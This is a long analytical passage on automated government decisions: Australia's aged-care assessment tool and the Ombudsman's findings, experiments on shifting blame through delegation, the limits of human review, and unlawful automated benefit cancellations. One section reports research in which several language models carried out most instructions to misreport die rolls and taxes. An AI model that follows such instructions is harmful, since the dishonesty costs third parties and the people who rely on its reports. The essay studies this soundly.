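The Senate referred the programme to a committee on 4 November 2025, three days after it started (Senate Community Affairs References Committee, *Support at Home Program*, 2025). In February 2026 Ryan asked Rae in the House of Representatives whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'", an allusion to Robodebt (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). Later that month MPs from outside the two main parties wrote to Rae about their constituents' difficulties with assessments (*Implementation of Aged Care Reforms*, 2026).

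In March, Rae was still saying that the tool was "doing a good job". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in April. In June the government ordered a rapid review of how the system set priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that the review would not cover human oversight.

On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, which the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) says they sponsored with the Coalition and Pocock. One Nation supported it too, and the governing Labor Party voted against. As Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes it, the bill would do three things:

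- let assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority
- make decision notices more transparent
- allow backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025

The bill would therefore let assessors raise a level that was too low but not lower one that was too high. The government argued that the bill would undermine fairness and slow people's access to care, according to Aged Care Insite. This objection is serious if the budget is fixed. Suppose A$1 million pays for 25 people at A$40,000 each, and assessors then raise funding for ten of them by A$10,000 each. The extra A$100,000 would have paid for two or three people still in the queue, and more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. But the objection is weaker in a year when the government underspends by A$1.4 billion.

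Shortly before the vote, the government offered a narrower change that would let assessors send some results to the System Governor, the Aged Care Act's title for the head of the health department, who could change them in "extenuating circumstances". By then it had also made an exception for people with motor neurone disease and introduced a temporary workaround involving a second assessment. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, took these changes as an admission that the tool did not work. They show at least that the government accepted that the tool failed for some people. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The opposition MP Andrew Wallace acknowledged this in *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments* and urged the government to allow a vote.

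### What the Ombudsman found

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how the system turned answers into results. The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt. One called for a clear route to review, explanations in plain language and public access to algorithms. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

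He also found that the department had not checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Unqualified assessors would make both the formula, which relies on their answers, and any override less reliable.

In his harshest comments, Anderson said that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He also challenged the department's strongest argument, consistency, by saying that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent.

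But he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that many of the results were inappropriate. The investigation could support that claim about the complaints, but not about the algorithm's results overall. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has said it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, though providers have a financial interest in higher funding. So the public evidence does not show whether the formula gives more people a wrong result than assessors did under the old system.

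In its response, the department pointed to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to change the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Data from those assessments could help to build a formula but could not show how the finished formula would work once nobody could overrule it.

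The two also disagreed about secrecy. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official added that the Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the equations in the third. A year later Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". An expert who had the equations could check them, as the official said, but Anderson was right that the public did not have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce people's results.

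Anderson recommended that parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to its narrower route for complex cases, which the government expects to open in January 2027. According to Head Topics, the Senate committee also called for an override at the point of assessment, one of 19 recommendations in its November interim report. Labor's senators reserved their comments, and the committee extended its inquiry until November 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority should reach parliament in the first half of 2027.

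### Responsibility, control and timing

People chose the questions, the equations and the ban on overrides, and they could have tested the ban before imposing it, so this case can be explained without a responsibility gap. Naming those people is harder. When asked who had removed the override, Pugh said only that the decision was "made by government", and he could not say when ministers were first briefed on the possibility of using an algorithm. This is an ordinary political version of the problem of many hands, and Rae has had to defend the decision in parliament and on the radio.

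The department's explanation to assessors was closer to agency laundering. In its talking points, the department told them that the rules did not allow a different level, which was its reading of the law. But the government had made those rules. A delegate who heard this explanation on the eve of the launch could easily have thought that the law left no one any choice, including the minister.

Control was very unequal. The government could change the rules for everyone. Assessors could influence a result only through their answers, which gave a sympathetic assessor a reason to distort them. Applicants could ask for a review, but they did not have the equations. The Senate could pass a bill but could not make it law by itself. The critics are right about control, because the delegate whom the law calls the decision-maker had almost no power over the decision.

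Defenders can reasonably reply that a single rule made scrutiny easier because, as with the liver score, complaints from different families were all about the same rule. Within a year, senators had questioned officials in public, the Ombudsman had judged the department's conduct and the department had published part of its method. If the 2027 review finds that a factor is badly weighted, the government can correct it for the whole country.

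That meets Bovens's definition of accountability except for the last step, consequences. The Ombudsman and the committee can only make recommendations, and the department has accepted much less than they asked for. Most of the changes came after people had received their results. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological illness, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The exception for motor neurone disease helped people with that illness sooner, much as exception points might in the liver scheme. For many others who dispute their level, the main remedy until January 2027 is the 28-day review.

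## Whether people use algorithms to avoid blame

When newspapers reported absurd results from Australia's home-care tool, the department pointed to the information assessors had entered. Critics of delegation expect this. They claim that people in charge will do things through an algorithm that they would not do in person, and that the public will blame them less for it. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a council might refuse more people when it used a formula but still get all the blame. Economists and psychologists have tested both claims, mostly by giving volunteers small sums of money and a chance to use the money unfairly.

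### Delegating to another person

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured how well people can shift blame by delegating a decision to another person. Students in Zurich, in groups of four, had 20 points per group to divide, with each point worth three Swiss francs. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, choose an unfair split that gave the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each, or let the second player decide. One of the other two could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

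When the first player chose the unfair split himself, he lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When he delegated and the second player chose it, he lost 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. First players delegated partly to avoid punishment, with 56 per cent doing so when they could be punished and only 17 per cent when they could not. In a ten-round version, victims did not punish delegators more as they gained experience, and first players delegated more often.

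Delegation protected the first player but hardly changed the results for the victims. Where punishment was possible, 61 per cent of groups ended up with the fair split when the first player could delegate and 63 per cent when he could not. Each version had fewer than 40 groups, however, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

In another version, closer to delegating to an algorithm, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which produced the unfair split four times in ten. When it did, he lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 if he chose the unfair split himself. Delegating to the die reduced the punishment by about a third, whereas delegating to a person had reduced it by about two-thirds.

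Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign blame according to how much each player raised the chance of the unfair result. Based on how often players made each choice, that chance was about 39 per cent before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40 per cent, and the second player's choice raised it to 100. By this measure, the first player caused 1 point of a 61-point rise, or less than 2 per cent of it. But he received about a quarter of the two players' punishment, perhaps because he could have chosen the fair split and did not. In the home-care example, the people who adopted the council's formula would have caused the whole rise by this measure, because the formula was certain to refuse a man with Colin's ratings.

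### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether people behave worse when they delegate to machines. In the first study, 597 Americans recruited online saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each spot they reported. The real rolls added up to 35 and the highest possible total was 60, so participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

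| How the participant reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Typed in each roll | 95% |
| By writing rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | Picked one of three sets of examples: honest, partly dishonest or always reporting a six | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

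Köbis and colleagues predicted that people would cheat more when they did not have to spell out the lie. They did not expect honesty to drop from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote rules, since someone who tells a program to report a six whenever the die shows a two has no excuse. Distance from the act seems to make lying easier even when it does not give people an excuse.

The figure of 15 per cent needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings, at the honest end, counted as honest. A participant who picked a setting at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. Köbis and colleagues' main findings held when they also analysed the numbers that the program reported. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the exact share of people who meant to cheat.

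A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose between reporting for themselves and delegating. Honesty rates among those who delegated were almost the same as in the first study. About half of the participants delegated under each method. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the method gave them an excuse. People do not seem to have delegated in order to get the excuse, though they used it once they had it.

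These results partly support the defenders of written rules. The council's formula resembles the second row of the table, because someone had to write down the 0.6. An agency that fits a model to past cases is closer to the third row, and one that tells a system to "reduce overpayments" is closer to the fourth. If officials behave like these participants, vaguer instructions will lead them to ask more often for things they would not put in writing.

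### What happens to a dishonest instruction

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for significantly more of it from the machine. In a similar experiment about tax, participants earned money and had to declare it, with 35 per cent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85 per cent of the income and machines 83 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

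The agents themselves differed much more. The researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 the instructions that asked for complete dishonesty. In the die-roll task, Llama carried out 79 per cent of them and the other three models carried out 98 per cent. In the tax task, the models carried out about 60 per cent. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money.

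Warnings reduced the cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, which the researchers added at the end of each user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, but the other three still followed dishonest instructions most of the time. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that dishonest conduct will probably increase as people delegate more, because developers currently design these systems to please their users. Developers have since replaced all four models, and cheating rates could be quite different for the models an agency would use today.

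This is some of the best evidence for the worry that institutions lose a check on their conduct when they stop needing people. If a manager told forty assessors to record every applicant as able to wash, many would probably refuse, but a program would carry out the instruction unless someone had anticipated it. However, Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. The manager's instruction would be in a log that an auditor could read.

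### Sharing a choice with a computer

Officials often share a decision with software instead of handing it over. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) studied shared decisions with a dictator game, an experiment in which one player divides money and the recipient has no say. A player who decided alone could choose an unequal split that gave them €2 more and the recipient €8 less. In the shared versions, two players stood to gain, and the unequal split went ahead only if both decision-makers chose it. The second decision-maker was either another person or a computer that copied how often people had chosen each option in an earlier session.

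Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) report that few people chose the selfish option when they decided alone, and more did when they shared the decision with a computer. People behaved much the same when they shared it with a person instead, and how responsible or guilty they said they felt did not differ significantly between the two. An earlier conference version of the paper, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), had reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, so the findings about feelings are less secure than those about choices.

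Some of the extra selfishness could have innocent explanations. In the shared versions, the unequal split also gave €2 to a third person, so someone who chose it could have been thinking of the partner too. Either player could also block that split, which made each one's choice matter less. Neither explanation has much to do with computers, so if sharing a decision makes people more selfish, a committee would have the same effect as a program.

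Other experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people divided $10 between themselves and a recipient and could bring ChatGPT into the decision. About 35 per cent did so, although it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less. But people who already meant to keep more of the money may have been more likely to involve it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect, in a game where group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Cooperation in that game also protects the person who delegates, whereas the council loses nothing when it refuses Colin.

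The same article mentions that Cohn and colleagues found people cheat about three times as much when they interact with a machine instead of a person. This finding concerns the people who deal with an agency, such as claimants who fill in an online form. It may be a reason for the agency to keep its clerks, but it is not evidence that officials use software to avoid blame.

### Whether observers are more lenient

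*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment on how people judge someone who delegates, run with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. For some the agent was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made mistakes as often as people did. The researchers picked one answer at random, and the other participant got extra money only if it was correct. That participant could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

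Most decision-makers still got a small reward on average after a wrong answer. In the machine group, people who had relied on their own wrong answer received €0.85, while people who had delegated received €1.30. In the human group, they received €0.73 and €0.83 respectively. The difference was statistically significant only in the machine group, and barely so (p = 0.041).

Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people to evade punishment, but they did not test whether the gap of 44 cents in one group was significantly larger than the gap of 10 cents in the other. One gap can be significant and the other not, even when the difference between them is not significant, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that a machine protects people from punishment better than a human delegate does. Participants did not exploit the leniency either. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm,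 56 per cent did so, compared with 46 per cent of those who could delegate to a human, which is not a significant difference. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate.

A human delegate gave the decision-maker a great deal of protection in Zurich and none in Germany. In Zurich, the delegate had chosen to take money from the victims, who could punish him for it. In Germany, the delegate had only got a puzzle wrong, and the victim could change only the decision-maker's pay. Blame shifts more easily when someone else is also at fault and can be punished. A caseworker who appears to have made the decision is easier to blame than a formula, which fits the idea of the moral crumple zone.

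People can also be judged more harshly for using a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, in which people could delegate a decision about returning money to a person or to an algorithm that copied human behaviour. Only about 27 per cent chose the algorithm. Impartial observers gave larger rewards to those who chose the person, whatever the outcome. People expect computers to solve puzzles but not to decide how to repay someone's trust, so they might be more lenient towards a council that uses software to add up hours than towards one that uses it to decide who deserves them.

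Studies conflict on whether advice from an algorithm reduces a person's responsibility as much as advice from a human. An MIT summary, *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), describes scenarios from courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare in which a person made a decision that seemed racially biased. Participants held that person less responsible when an AI system had contributed, but a human adviser reduced responsibility by about as much. The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), observers considered selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a human's, but punished both groups equally. Observers punished selfish people less after selfish advice than after no advice, and more when they had ignored advice to be kind.

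Both studies suggest that having an adviser matters more than whether the adviser is human. The last finding implies that an official who refuses Colin care looks worse if a tool recommended the care, but has an excuse if the tool recommended refusal.

Attempts to shift blame can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson tell recipients about an unfair division of money. Recipients punished both more when the spokesperson delivered the news and there was room to shift blame, partly because of how spokespeople delivered it. By contrast, in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people treated partners who had chosen to delegate to a language model about as well as partners whose decisions the model had taken over at random. Those partners had not yet hurt anyone, so people had less reason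 to resent them.

### Discrimination and physical harm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies about hiring. In one, participants read that either a personnel officer or an algorithm had given women's applications lower ratings, a story based on a tool that Amazon developed and scrapped. Across the studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to hold the organisation responsible or find it legally liable. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

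Bigman and colleagues' explanation is that people get angry at discrimination partly because they think prejudice motivated it, and they do not think software can be prejudiced. Consistent with this, participants were more outraged when the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexism. So the leniency depends on observers not considering the people who made the software.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict this. The researchers gave 5,904 Americans dozens of short scenarios, in versions that differed only in whether a person or a machine had acted. They found that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. Observers can blame a junior employee for a mistake, but if a program makes it, the next person up is the manager. On this evidence, automation would expose the people in charge to blame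 instead of protecting them from it.

Both can be right. Suppose observers would assign 7 points of blame to Colin's caseworker for refusing him and 3 to the director. If a formula refuses him, they might be less angry and assign only 5 points, but give 4 of them to the director, who then gets more blame even though the total has halved. This would not explain why Bigman's participants also blamed the organisation less, but the kind of harm might. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judge humans mainly by the combination of harm and intention, and machines mainly by the harm alone. Their participants were harsher on humans in scenarios about unfairness, as Bigman's were, and harsher on machines in scenarios about physical injury.

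People might therefore put little blame on a council whose formula refused women more often than men, but more on one whose formula left Colin to wander into traffic. Most refusals of benefits fall between these cases, because they cause hardship, but slowly and usually without any sign of malice.

Observers can also put some of the blame on the tool, although nobody can hold it to account. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people see even a basic AI assistant as sharing responsibility with its user, although they describe it as a tool.

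### From 25 cents to a welfare agency

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers. Bigman and colleagues' group of more than 150 Norwegian technology workers was the closest to a professional sample. Even those who knew a lot about AI were less outraged by algorithmic discrimination than by human discrimination, but they were judging somebody else's decision. Officials, managers and clinicians make such decisions for a living, under professional rules and in front of colleagues. They may be more careful than a volunteer with 25 cents at stake, but they may also have far more to hide.

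In the Zurich experiment, the victims knew who had delegated, what else he could have done and how much he gained. The public lacks this information. Colin's family, for example, know none of it about the council. Blame may therefore be easier to avoid in government than in the laboratory, and the claim of agency laundering depends on people not knowing these things.

Other features of public life make it harder to avoid blame by delegating. Each victim in the laboratory judged one decision, once and alone, while a formula gives thousands of people the same grievance. Opposition politicians and journalists gain from tracing a decision back to a minister, and they can spend years doing it. Bigman's participants were reluctant to find a company liable for its algorithm, but courts need not share that reluctance, and a statute can specify in advance whose decision it was, as Australia's disability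 law does.

Governments also have motives for automation that the experiments deliberately excluded, such as cost, speed and consistency. If an agency refuses more people after it adopts an algorithm, the reason could be that officials wanted to avoid blame, that the budget fell, or that caseworkers had been too generous before. The threefold rise in delegation in Zurich is convincing because only the possibility of punishment had changed. No comparable experiment here shows people choosing a machine to avoid punishment, and Feier and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. But ministers have advisers whose job is to think about blame, and they may notice the opportunity sooner than students in a 45-minute experiment.

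## Whether a human reviewer keeps control of the decision

Agencies that adopt an algorithm usually promise that a person will check its results. In the home-care example, the council could let its assessors overrule the formula, but whether that helped Colin would depend on five conditions. His assessor needs the authority to change the result, which Australia's home-care assessors lack. She needs information that the formula does not use, such as the police report, and the time to read it. She needs enough skill to tell an unusual case from an ordinary one. She also needs an incentive to disagree, or at least no penalty for it. She will mostly agree with the formula if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a conversation with her manager.

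Official policies cover authority in much more detail than the other four. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. An agency can avoid these restrictions by having someone approve each result without looking at it. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it, though they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all other relevant information.

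### When checking reduces errors

A reviewer with all the authority she needs can still make the results worse. Suppose the formula decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of those errors, but she also overturns 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 new errors. The council ends up with 105 errors instead of 100.

In general, let e be the share of results that the formula gets wrong, f the share of wrong results that the reviewer fixes, and s the share of correct results that she spoils. Checking reduces errors only if

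e × f > (1 − e) × s

If she spoils 5 per cent of correct results, the share of errors she must fix to break even depends on how good the formula is:

| Formula's errors per 1,000 | Correct results she spoils | Share of errors she must fix |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
| 20 | 49 | Impossible |

The more accurate a formula is, the harder it is to improve its results by checking them. Green connects this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation". An organisation brings in a machine because the machine does a task better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge when the machine is wrong.

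The council would do better to send the reviewer only the doubtful cases. Suppose it picks out 200 unusual applications that contain 80 of the 100 errors. If she is as accurate as before, she fixes 40 per cent of the 80 errors, or 32, and wrongly changes 5 per cent of the 120 correct results, or 6. Total errors fall from 100 to 74. The gain depends on the council knowing which cases are doubtful, and a formula can be badly wrong about someone who looks ordinary on the form.

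The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If the 40 errors she fixed were refusals of people who badly needed care, and the 45 she added were grants to people who nearly qualified, many of us would prefer the 105 errors. The calculation also assumes each case has a right answer. An assessor who overrules the formula because she thinks danger should count for more than bodily dependence is changing the council's policy for one man, rather than correcting an error.

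### Staff who resisted wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of the best evidence that reviewers can notice a machine's errors. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 a statistical tool has scored each case for them from 1 to 20, using public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or referred again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen some incorrect scores.

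De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017 and compared them with what staff did. Staff paid attention to the tool. Among cases whose correct score put them in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool to 71 per cent after it. But they also used their own judgement. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases, compared with about 30 per cent of other cases with scores in that range. Social workers who visited the families then offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so the hotline staff seem to have had good reasons for their suspicions.

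They were worse at dismissing false alarms. They declined to investigate 43 per cent of the cases that had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 34 per cent of all cases with the label. By the arithmetic above, this would have reduced errors only if at least 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. That test is too harsh, because an investigation can be the wrong decision even when the score is correct. The caller may have described something trivial, or the county may have investigated the family a month earlier. But the gap between 34 and 43 per cent is small for a group that could look up the correct records.

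De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons the staff did as well as they did. The staff could see both the underlying records and the score, they had learned the job before the tool existed, and the tool showed no explanation that might have persuaded them to stop looking. The study could not test these reasons because it looked back at an accident instead of running an experiment. New staff who have always worked with a score may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

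Staff in the same county also reduced a racial gap in investigations. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues calculated that following the tool alone would have led to an investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points.

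### Staff who went along

From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Their reasons for leaving it unchanged included lack of time, fear of their supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

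A low override rate does not prove that reviewers are failing, since a formula that was nearly always right would also produce one. It seems unlikely that a short questionnaire could judge people's prospects of work that accurately. But we can be sure only if we know which results were wrong, so experiments that plant errors are more informative.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. The sample was small and nobody's health was at stake, but the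 bad advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they had the training, the relevant facts and the authority to reject it.

Researchers have found much the same in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 kinds of job. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When a simulated AI system's recommendations strongly favoured one group, they chose applicants from that group up to about 90 per cent of the time. The participants were online volunteers, who may care less than recruiters about choosing the right person.

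The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The two groups followed their system's recommendations equally often, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. This is a problem of incentives, which more information about the system would not necessarily solve.

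It is less clear that people trust machines too much in particular. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments about decisions on teachers' contracts. Participants saw the same prediction attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In all three experiments, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. So some of what looks like automation bias may be deference to advice of any kind, and reviewers might miss a human adviser's mistakes just as easily.

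In the second experiment, people were also more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The civil servants did not do this. They took part soon after a national scandal about discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. If so, officials can learn to resist a bias, though they may not stay alert once the scandal fades.

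Reviewers who do disagree with an algorithm can introduce their own biases. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and that they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A general rule that a person must have the final say would have allowed discretion to widen a racial gap in these courts as well as to narrow one in Allegheny.

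### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green concludes from such evidence that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies ask of them. He argues that the policies also do harm by making it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. An agency can tell critics of a flawed tool that a person will catch its mistakes, and then stop worrying about the tool. His main example is the Loomis case, in which the court accepted the risk score because the score had not determined the sentence. There is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. If the score does change some sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough for that, and a judge's discretion does not show that it was.

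He also complains that human oversight policies can shift blame onto the people who use the system. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies that made the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers had done a poor job, but the chief and the companies had given them the system. A policy that names the officer as the safeguard helps to create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system's failure.

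Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision. It should rule out uses that violate basic rights and rely less on an algorithm when the decision needs more discretion or the algorithm is less trustworthy. If the agency plans to have people check the results, it must show by experiment that they can, testing members of the public first and then the staff who will do the job. Second, the agency publishes this justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. He compares this to a law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

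The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system. They would find it hard to blame a clerk afterwards if they had signed a document claiming that the clerk could cope. Finding out in a trial that reviewers miss errors also does much less harm than finding out from complaints.

But in mixed cases, Green would keep decisions entirely human unless research shows that the algorithm helps, and he does not ask for similar proof that officials decide well on their own. The Miami judges who disagreed so widely about Colombian asylum seekers did so without an algorithm, and no agency had to justify that arrangement before using it. Elected bodies can also approve proposals without much scrutiny, as New Zealand's parliament did with its automation bill. And Green gives the Allegheny study only half a sentence, although it is one of the few studies of staff making real decisions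 with wrong scores. The evidence supports the weaker claim that oversight works under some conditions and that agencies rarely check whether those conditions hold.

### A discretion that the software left out

Australia's unemployment benefit shows how a reviewer can lose control of a decision without anyone choosing to take that control away. People on the benefit have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, they collect demerits for missing tasks, and those who keep missing them enter a "penalty zone". They lose one week's payment for the first failure there and two weeks' for the second. The third failure cancels their payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

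Under the law until April 2022, an official "must" apply the penalty if someone in the penalty zone had no reasonable excuse for a failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was an appropriate response to that person's failure. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

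The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that officials never considered whether to cancel the payment. They judged the person's excuse and recorded the failure, and the computer then cancelled the payment immediately, as it had before the law changed. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, but only about 16 per cent of those using the employment service.

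An official took part in each of these decisions, so they would have satisfied a rule that only required a human in the loop. The official had the legal authority to spare the person and may well have had the time and skill. But the software also used the answer to one question as the answer to a second, and nobody had told the official that the second question existed.

The fault began with a misunderstanding inside the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which wrote the policy. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff knew what the new wording implied. Services Australia, which pays the benefit, asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". DEWR answered that the bill was intended to support existing practice, and Services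 Australia seems to have dropped the matter. Later quality checks missed the error, partly because both agencies assumed the automated step was lawful.

External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, and DEWR took almost ten more months to stop the cancellations. Parliament had also required DEWR's head to set formal protections for people using digital employment services, but more than three years later she had not done so.

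DEWR's compensation scheme gives a rough estimate of how many people would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully, because DEWR decided to compensate only those people. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR had recommended compensation in 651 cases by 1 December 2025, about two-thirds of the people affected. Staff reviewed these cases during a public controversy and may have been more generous than a busy official would have been in 2022. But even if the true figure was half as large, more than 300 people would have kept their payments if a human had really made the decision.

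The second report also covered decisions where officials did use their judgement. Before someone enters the penalty zone, an official at Services Australia interviews them to assess whether they can meet their requirements. The official relies partly on records from the employment service provider, usually an outside contractor, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that these were often minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of findings that a person was not capable rested on information that the person had only just disclosed. In the cases the investigators examined, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves to an official they had never met. Colin's daughter gave him this advantage before the council's panel, and the fact that some people have it and others don't is one of the main reasons for preferring a formula.

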